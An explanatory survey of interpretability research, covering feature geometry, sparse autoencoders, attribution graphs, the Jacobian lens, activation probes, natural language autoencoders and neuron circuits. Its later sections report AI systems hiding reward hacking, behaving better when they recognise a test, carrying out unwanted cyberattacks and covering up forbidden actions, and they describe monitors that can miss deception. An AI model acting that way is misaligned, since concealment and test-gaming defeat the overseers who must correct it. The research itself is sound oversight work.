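A circle is useful for calendar arithmetic. If the seven days are evenly spaced around it, they are about 51 degrees apart, so adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees, and Saturday plus two days lands on Monday without a special rule. Earlier researchers had found circles like this in small networks trained only on arithmetic that wraps around. Engels and colleagues intervened on such circles in two large models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and showed that the models use them for sums with days and months.

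Circles are compatible with the version of the linear representation hypothesis that Chris Olah gave in Anthropic's 2024 update. Each point on a circle is still a direction, so a probe can find the direction for "Tuesday". Olah compared such a feature to an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which is more basic than the others.

### How a sparse autoencoder covers a curve

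The sparsity penalty is lower when every common activation has a latent pointing along it. For a circle, that means many latents spaced around it. Rebuilding the same points from only four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, would take 4/π (about 1.27) times as much total strength on average.

Suppose n latents are evenly spaced, points fill the circle evenly, and only the nearest latent is active. The average squared error is then about

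3.3 / n²

so ten latents leave an error of about 3% and twenty leave about 0.8%. Every extra latent helps a little, and this can distort how a dictionary grows. If the circle matters on one token in a thousand, its 41st latent reduces the total error about as much as the first latent for a new concept that occurs once in ten million tokens. Training would give the circle about 40 latents before giving the rare concept any.

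The problem is worse for shapes with more dimensions. On a shape with D dimensions, the error falls only as n^(−2/D). For D = 4, doubling the number of latents removes about 30% of the error, compared with 75% for a circle. If the error with one latent is 1, the same comparison for D = 4 gives the common shape about 300 latents before the rare concept gets one. As a dictionary grows, its loss could therefore keep falling while it finds few new concepts. Its latents might also all have sensible descriptions, since each would respond to a small part of the same shape.

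### Seven days or a continuous ring

How much this matters depends on whether activations fill the curve. Olah suggested that one sign of a continuous feature would be "midnight on Tuesday" lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues reported such evidence, with early times of day shifting the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each day of the week, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the activation along it in an early layer. The output changed little near each average and rapidly between averages. Doing the same in a layer close to the output produced a smoother change.

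Times of day shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but a change of the same size in a direction outside the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day mostly in dimensions outside the circle.

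In nearly 33,000 excerpts from web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. The weekday circle therefore looks more like seven separate states arranged in a ring. Seven latents could cover it without much waste, but a list of them would not show the calendar order that the model uses for arithmetic.

The result concerns one concept, and other shapes may be continuous. Gupta and colleagues list reports of helices for numbers, maps of places and times, and curved sets of activations that encode degrees of belief. They note that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its computation, so each shape needs its own causal test.

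### Features spread over several layers

A concept with a single direction may still be spread across several layers. In this case, called cross-layer superposition, each layer contributes part of the feature, so the output of any one layer contains only a fragment. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gave this as one reason for training autoencoders on the residual stream, where the contributions of earlier layers add up. But a dictionary for one point in the residual stream cannot show which layers contributed to a feature, and separate dictionaries for every layer tend to list the same feature many times.

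Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by using a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the third layer's output, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁ lists the activity of the latents in layer 1 and D₁₃ holds the directions they write in layer 3. Training adds up the squared errors over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for very active latents. A feature that persists through ten layers can then be one latent instead of ten.

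The team replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with the transcoder. With 10 million latents, this replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest tokens. The 50% figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which Anthropic trained a transcoder with 30 million latents.

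A model that agrees half the time is a poor stand-in for the original. For each prompt they studied, they therefore added the difference between the two back in as an error term. They also held fixed the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and one latent's direct effect on another becomes a simple product:

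effect = activity of the first latent × weight connecting the two

A diagram of these effects is called an attribution graph. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Even then, a person often has to sort hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections into groups.

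### A two-step inference in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph showed two parallel routes from Dallas to Austin. In one, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". The other route was more direct.

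The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents reduced the activity of the Texas latents but had little effect on the "say a capital" latents, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" latents made the model continue with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and switched on California latents taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because the answer changed to the capital of the new state.

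In another experiment, Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. Latents for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. Steering these latents changed the last word only when it was done at the line break. The team found latents for planned words in about half the poems it examined.

*ADAG* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, describes very similar circuits for the state-capital question in Haiku and in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. So the two-step process is not unique to one company's model or one transcoder.

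### What attribution graphs leave out

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Attention is a large part of what the graphs leave out. They show what information moves from one token to another but not why. In one example, the model had to abbreviate a made-up name, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the word "National" seemed to have little influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended, which the graph holds fixed. The graph would leave out the main step in any task where the hard part is choosing which earlier statement to use.

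The transcoder can also get the order of steps wrong. Suppose layer 1 of a network computes y from x, and layer 2 computes z from y. A faithful description needs an active latent in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can produce the same outputs with one latent in layer 1, which detects x and writes both y and z. This uses fewer active latents, so the sparsity penalty is lower, but the resulting graph shows x causing z directly. Changing y would then change z in the real network but not in the transcoder.

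*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful* demonstrates this failure in a toy network whose true circuit is known. The transcoders represented multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The post also reports preliminary signs of the problem in real language models. In the Dallas example, this bias makes the Texas step more convincing, since it appeared even though training favors skipping intermediate steps. The evidence for the direct route from Dallas to Austin is weaker, because the transcoder might have created that route.

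### Reasoning written over thousands of tokens

All of these examples involve predicting a word or finishing a line. A model that reasons in writing runs once for every token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next run, so the state of the argument is partly in the activations and partly in the text.

An attribution graph explains one output token, so a solution of 5,000 tokens would need 5,000 graphs. The graphs would also be enormous, because with about a hundred latents active per token, the whole text has 500,000 active latents and up to 125 billion pairs of them. Attention determines which of thousands of earlier tokens the model uses when it returns to an assumption or corrects a mistake, and most of the important connections may run through it.

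An easier approach is to look for single latents that are active during reasoning, in autoencoders like those that Goodfire trained on DeepSeek R1. But written reasoning has a distinctive vocabulary, so a latent that fires on the model's solutions and not on ordinary prose may respond only to words such as "wait", "therefore" and "alternatively". The latent probably detects the words if inserting them into a recipe activates it, and probably detects something more if it stays active on a real argument rewritten without them.

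Steering alone cannot show that a latent carries part of the reasoning itself. Raising a latent that merely promotes "wait" makes the model write "wait", and text after that word usually reconsiders what came before. The model could then reason for longer, and perhaps more accurately, just because it wrote the word. Showing that the latent carries part of the reasoning would require changing a particular intermediate conclusion and seeing the later steps change to match, as in the swap from Texas to California.

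### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to read a model's intermediate conclusions without training a dictionary. The method takes the idea of finding the direction that makes "she" more likely than "he" and applies it to every token in the model's vocabulary.

The method starts from the Jacobian, a table that lists how much each number in the final residual stream would change if each number at an earlier layer changed slightly. The team calculated it for many positions in a thousand short texts and took the average:

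J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The average covers the effect on the current token and on all later tokens in the text. The model has a table U that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. Multiplying U by the average, J, gives UJ, which has one row per token. Each row is a direction at the earlier layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens calculates UJh for an activation h and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

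The selection property is therefore a direction's average effect on what the model will output. On a single text, a direction's effect depends on what the model is computing there. Averaging over many texts leaves a general tendency to output the word at some point.

The logit lens, an older method, applies U directly to the activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final layer. It works poorly in early layers. The tuned lens learns a map for each layer that best predicts the model's final output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the tuned lens gave "red" from early in the middle layers onwards, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

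### Testing the intermediate steps

The lens could show "Mars" even if the model did not use that concept, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested the effect of swapping concepts. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but "spider" appeared in the lens. When the researchers exchanged the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

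Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model represents the concept before it computes the answer, and it is evidence against the simpler explanation that the "spider" direction contains some "8". In Opus 4.5, the steps of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 also appeared in order, first 21, then 42, then 49.

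Another experiment is relevant to every method that selects directions by reconstruction. The team built a representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations, without the lens. They split it into the part that a few lens directions could rebuild, usually 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. They then swapped each part on 90 two-step questions:

| What they swapped | Share of answers that changed as predicted |
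|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| Part of the average that lens directions rebuild | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 6% |

The model mostly used the smaller part for this kind of reasoning, so a sparse autoencoder could explain most of the variance in these representations and still reconstruct that part badly.

The team also compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens recovered the most concepts on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts. It beat the other two lenses even when averaged over only ten texts. The usual thousand texts contain only 128,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what a large sparse autoencoder needs. However, the calculation takes one backward pass for every number in the residual stream.

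### What the lens misses

The lens can only name concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens shows only "black". A variant that averages activations from passages leading up to a chosen word can recover "blackmail", but only if someone has already put the word on a list. The lens also shows little useful information in roughly the first third of the layers.

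Some computations don't use these directions. Given a Spanish passage and asked for an author in the same language, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez. After the "Spanish" direction was swapped for the "French" one, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish with or without the swap, so it must also represent the language in some other form. The model could also break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. Numbers appeared when it had to report the width, and changing them changed the width it reported but not the line breaks.

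Swaps were also unreliable for some kinds of concept. In a test that applied the same swap to different questions, such as questions about a country's capital, language and continent, 76 of 192 trials succeeded. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

### Other models and improved versions

Unlike most methods for finding directions, the Jacobian lens may work worse in small models. *J-Lens*, a post on a failed replication, reports that the logit lens did better at nearly every layer of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. The replication used only 30 texts, but using 150 barely changed the result. One measure was how highly the lens ranked the correct answer. A low score on that measure is not surprising, because the Jacobian lens was also the worst of three methods at predicting Claude's next token. However, the post reports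 that it also lost on a test that its theory predicts it should win.

*R-lens* presents a modified version that treats certain non-linear factors, such as the model's normalisation, as constants when calculating the Jacobian. This is meant to stop errors from building up over many layers. Across several open models, the change gave no advantage in the smallest ones and a growing advantage in larger ones, with the greatest in the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a question about the country where sushi originated, the new version showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the original only at layer 14. In nearly all the models, ablating the new version's directions for intermediate concepts also reduced accuracy more than ablating the original's, so the earlier readings reflect directions the models use and are not just better guesses.

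In Anthropic's October 2026 update, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey describe a further version, the J++ lens. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. It also includes the change from *R-lens* and filters out meaningless tokens. They report that it recovers intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier version, but give no figures.

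Researchers have begun to apply the lens to written reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's solutions to addition problems, at 30 points where the model had to use a carried digit. The paper treats the readings as descriptions, not as evidence that the model uses the carried digit. The sample favours clear cases, and the lens was calculated from the base model and not recalculated after later training changed how the model reasons.

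The lens may also be better suited to the next few words than to a long argument. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analysed its mathematics and concluded that it mainly reflects a few concepts the model is likely to express soon. Anthropic's version averages over texts of 128 tokens, so it does not measure how an activation affects a conclusion thousands of tokens later.

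## Whether the directions are useful in large models

Large language models have no planted features or known board states to check directions against, and partly random dictionaries do nearly as well as trained ones on some of the substitute measures. By 2025, several teams had therefore turned to practical tasks with known answers, such as spotting harmful requests. A dictionary that contains the concepts a model uses should help with at least some of these tasks, and simpler methods provide a baseline for it to beat.

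### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published one such test in 2025. They expected sparse autoencoders to do best on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use thousands of numbers in the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They thought a probe limited to a few latents would be more likely to find the concept itself.

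They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked how many words it contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks and other ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

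An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent separated even the training examples well. About twenty latents together did, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they performed clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem is that the dictionary loses information. Linear probes fitted to the reconstructed activations scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the originals on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Another possible reason is that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for it. The result shows that someone building a detector for harmful requests should use the linear probe, but given this second possibility, it doesn't show that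 the autoencoder failed to find the model's concepts.

### Comparisons on many tasks

A single task might happen to suit probes, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They worked mainly on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they picked the sparse autoencoder latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a linear probe to those. They compared the results with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including a linear probe and a small neural network.

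They imagined a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. They compared the test scores this researcher would get with and without the latent-based probes. With plenty of data, the researcher chose a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. An extra method can lower the score because it sometimes does best on the validation set by luck.

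The latents brought no average improvement even in conditions that should have favoured them. The team cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs, the latents often did worse than an ordinary linear probe. One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" after a change of language. The top eight latents for this task included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC by just 0.024.

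*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong enough baseline. The researchers had hoped for the opposite result.

Steering gave similar results. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested methods for steering models and detecting concepts on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Asking for a concept in the prompt steered the models better than any other method, and fine-tuning came second. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

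SAEBench (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight kinds of test. Designs that reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity did not reliably do better on the practical tests. Matryoshka autoencoders were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. This suggests that research aimed at lowering reconstruction error had partly been optimising the wrong thing, although Chanin's audit found some of the benchmark's measures unreliable.

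### Finding what nobody had labelled

All these tasks start with a labelled concept, which suits a probe. Autoencoders might be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. For example, the DeepMind team noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts in an early version of the dataset contained questions. The team corrected the dataset before fitting the final probes, so the autoencoder helped produce the near-perfect linear probe.

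Dictionaries have also turned up concepts that few people would have thought to label. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by the DeepMind team, gives the example that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Once a latent suggests such a concept, researchers can label examples of it and fit a probe.

The best-known test of this kind of discovery is an auditing game, in which investigators examine a model that its developers have deliberately given a hidden objective. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training data included documents about a fictitious study of 52 supposed biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases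 and conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and probing conversations. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not discover it.

Later tests with AI auditors suggest that this result is weaker evidence for autoencoders than it appears. The auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the target's own data and failed with one whose training data left out the fictitious documents. The first autoencoder may have been mainly a complicated way to search for the incriminating text.

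Many researchers, including those at DeepMind, concluded from results like these that dictionaries suit exploration and probes trained on labelled data suit detection. The evidence about detection is strong, because it covers many tasks and includes cases designed to favour the dictionaries' latents. The evidence about exploration is weaker, because Kantamneni and colleagues could also find accidental patterns in a dataset by looking at which ordinary texts gave a linear probe its highest readings. Dictionaries do help people explore, but there is little evidence that they find things simpler methods would miss.

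### Probes at the frontier

Developers now use probes fitted to labelled examples to monitor some of the largest models. The model has already computed the activations, so checking a token takes little more than one dot product. The main difficulty is that real inputs differ from the examples used to fit the probe.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) describes probes for requests to help with cyberattacks. Existing designs handled short inputs well but often failed on long ones. The way a probe combines its readings from different tokens shows why this can happen. One common design gives token i a score sᵢ and a weight of

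e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + …)

then takes the weighted average. Suppose one revealing token has a score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0. In a text of 100 tokens, the revealing token gets 60% of the weight. In a text of 10,000 tokens it gets 1.5%, so thousands of harmless tokens drown it out.

The DeepMind team used the highest readings instead of a weighted average over all tokens, so that extra harmless text no longer dilutes the signal. This largely solved the problem with long inputs, but the probes also needed more varied training data to handle other changes, such as new jailbreaks. The work informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

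The same team found that a probe works best as a first filter, with a language model checking what it flags. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags about 10,100 requests, fewer than one in a hundred of which are harmful. The probe's flags are useless as final verdicts, but the language model, which takes more compute, has to check only about 1% of the requests.

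OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for monitoring the company's own use of its models. Activation probes come first, followed by a reviewing model and an investigating agent. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these results. Individual neurons are an alternative that needs no training, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that they are usually worse than classifiers fitted to labels at detecting harmful text.

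### Replacing the dictionary with a description

A probe answers only the question it was trained on, and a dictionary offers a fixed list of concepts that someone still has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary text. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description z of a few paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. The loss is

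|h − R(z)|²

averaged over many activations, so the selection property is again reconstruction. Sparsity no longer plays a part, because the limited length of the text restricts what can pass through.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The gradient does not pass back through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a smaller error.

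The loss does not require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. After full training, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced this only slightly, so the reconstructions probably did not depend on a code hidden in the wording.

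The reconstructor can also turn descriptions back into directions. The researchers repeated the couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, which planned to end the second line with "rabbit", as Claude Haiku 3.5 had. They edited the description of the activation at the line break to mention a mouse, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference between the outputs. This worked about half the time, with the new line usually ending in "mouse" or "house".

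### What the descriptions contributed to audits

During safety testing, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user early on as a non-native English speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the auditing game with AI auditors, using a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, both trained only on generic text. Auditors without access to the training data found the hidden objective 12–15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder's descriptions, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but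 not for the idea that connected them.

An auditor that finds the answer one time in seven is still weak. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target model, so it had already learned about the fictitious study, even though its later training data did not include the study. When auditors could search only the pretraining data, which contained the study, simple searches worked well and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions raised the success rate of auditors who could search all the training data, perhaps because these auditors otherwise searched mostly the data from later stages and overlooked the study.

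The same method suggests that models often recognise tests without saying so. The descriptions mentioned a test for 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behaviour while coding, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was being tested, and tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic, so the descriptions probably reflect something real. But the researchers counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens had a description that mentioned a test, so the percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

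The most serious risk is that the verbalizer makes things up. It often invented details of the input text, such as quotations, and further training did not reduce this. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes or recurred across neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the input against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Because a verbalizer is a whole language model, it can invent much more than a linear probe can. Given an activation that encodes only "exam-style question", it could infer that the model suspects a test. Its early training may add to this problem, because it used summaries in which Claude guessed what a language model would be "thinking about".

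The method is also slow. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 5 million tokens. The method therefore could not monitor all of a model's traffic, which a probe can do. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

### Two teams change their priorities

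Google DeepMind's team had already made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority after negative results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it went further and gave up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team wrote that this goal still seemed far out of reach, and that the field's practical successes had come from partial understanding. It also thought it had spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders' scores on sparsity and reconstruction without learning whether autoencoders were useful. It now starts from a practical problem, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress on a task with a clear result.

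The main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction that represented this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this ordinary steering.

The post excludes toy models and small language models such as GPT-2 Small from the settings it recommends by default, because researchers could easily end up studying quirks that do not carry over to the largest models. The team still sees room for projects on these models but wants a stronger argument for each one.

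Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

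His reasons concern new demands more than failed methods. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Monitors that read only the text may therefore miss more. AI systems have also carried out unwanted cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

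### The case for full decomposition

Some researchers think the retreat is premature. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the early evidence that networks tangle their concepts together. If so, the disappointing results come from trying to replace a network's own parts with a learned dictionary, and are weak evidence about whether anyone can understand those parts directly. Cammarata proposes using large numbers of AI agents to study them. Researchers working on parameter decomposition also want to explain the network's own computation, although their largest full decompositions are of models about the size of GPT-2 Small.

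*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, objects to the practical tests themselves. It argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric, and that a verbalizer may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. The DeepMind team recognises part of this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception. Probes trained on labelled examples also miss any misbehaviour that nobody has thought to label, which a full account of the network's computation could in principle reveal.

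A more general argument for basic science is that its most important results are often hard to predict and might never come from projects chosen for near-term use. The DeepMind team accepts that this may be true and wants some researchers to continue with ambitious work. But it argues that many researchers already prefer such work for its intellectual appeal, so the next one to join the field would probably do more good on a practical problem.

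## Reading individual neurons in large models

If the field misread its early evidence, as Cammarata argues, large models may need no fitted directions. A neuron's directions are already in the network's weights, so they don't depend on a dictionary's random seed and leave no reconstruction error. Researchers turned away from neurons largely because of results from small and early networks, such as the toy models, the image classifier InceptionV1 and the one-layer language model whose median neuron was rated 0 out of 14 for interpretability in 2023. In 2026 several teams returned to studying neurons, this time in models with billions of parameters.

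### Gated neurons and their two signs

The neurons in most current language models are more complicated than a ReLU. In the common SwiGLU design, each neuron takes two readings of its input x and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The first reading acts as a gate. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth version of ReLU, close to z when z is large and close to 0 when z is very negative. The neuron then adds its activation a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore has two directions for reading and one for writing.

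When g·x is 2, the gate is open, and the activation is about 5.3 if u·x is 3 and about −5.3 if u·x is −3. When g·x is −2, the same values of u·x give only about −0.7 and 0.7. A gated neuron can therefore have a strongly negative activation, in which case it adds a multiple of −w. Researchers call the two signs poles and often describe them separately, because a neuron whose function differs by sign looks polysemantic to anyone who ignores the sign.

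A neuron's output can also be easier to interpret than the inputs that make it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so "John" lies along −w. The name doesn't appear in an automated description of when the neuron fires.

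### Circuits built from neurons

How do neurons compare with sparse autoencoders at isolating what a model uses for a task? Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, chiefly with subject-verb agreement. The model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They scored each neuron by

score = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

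where a and a′ are its activations on the two sentences and m is the model's preference for the correct verb. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the preference survived. They also did the reverse, fixing only the chosen neurons, which should make the preference disappear.

In a model with roughly 460,000 neurons, about 200 were enough for almost perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of autoencoder latents had to be at least as large to reach the same quality.

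Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons. First, researchers had used the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together and no activation function singles out the axes. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. Second, the usual gradient estimate was noisy. Arora and colleagues treated the non-linear factors as constants when calculating the gradient, much as the improved Jacobian lens does, and this closed the remaining gap with one backward pass instead of ten.

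A small set of units can still be hard to interpret, so the team also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the model. They found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups that matched those Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder. Steering any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group produced capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, turning a single "say a capital" neuron up or down could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

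This account leaves out the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit, though. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Other neurons may also be able to do the same computation as the chosen ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of neuron groups like these in three families of language models, and reports that more than one group can be sufficient. In one study, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from another input led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Finding a small group that controls the output is good evidence that those neurons can carry the computation, but weaker evidence that the model depends on them.

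### Another explanation for mixed neurons

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that neurons have a reputation for being hard to interpret because the networks researchers studied first had problems. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

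He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have mixed them the most. He found that their neurons were also broadly readable but represented coarser concepts. One neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. This is his best evidence against superposition as the cause, although it comes from image classifiers and depends on his own judgement of what is readable.

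Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron comes to detect features related to those it already detects. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". On this account, the neuron's history explains its mixture of features. Under superposition, the network might combine almost any features that rarely occur together, so a researcher would learn very little from the mixture.

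The most famous mixed neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review.

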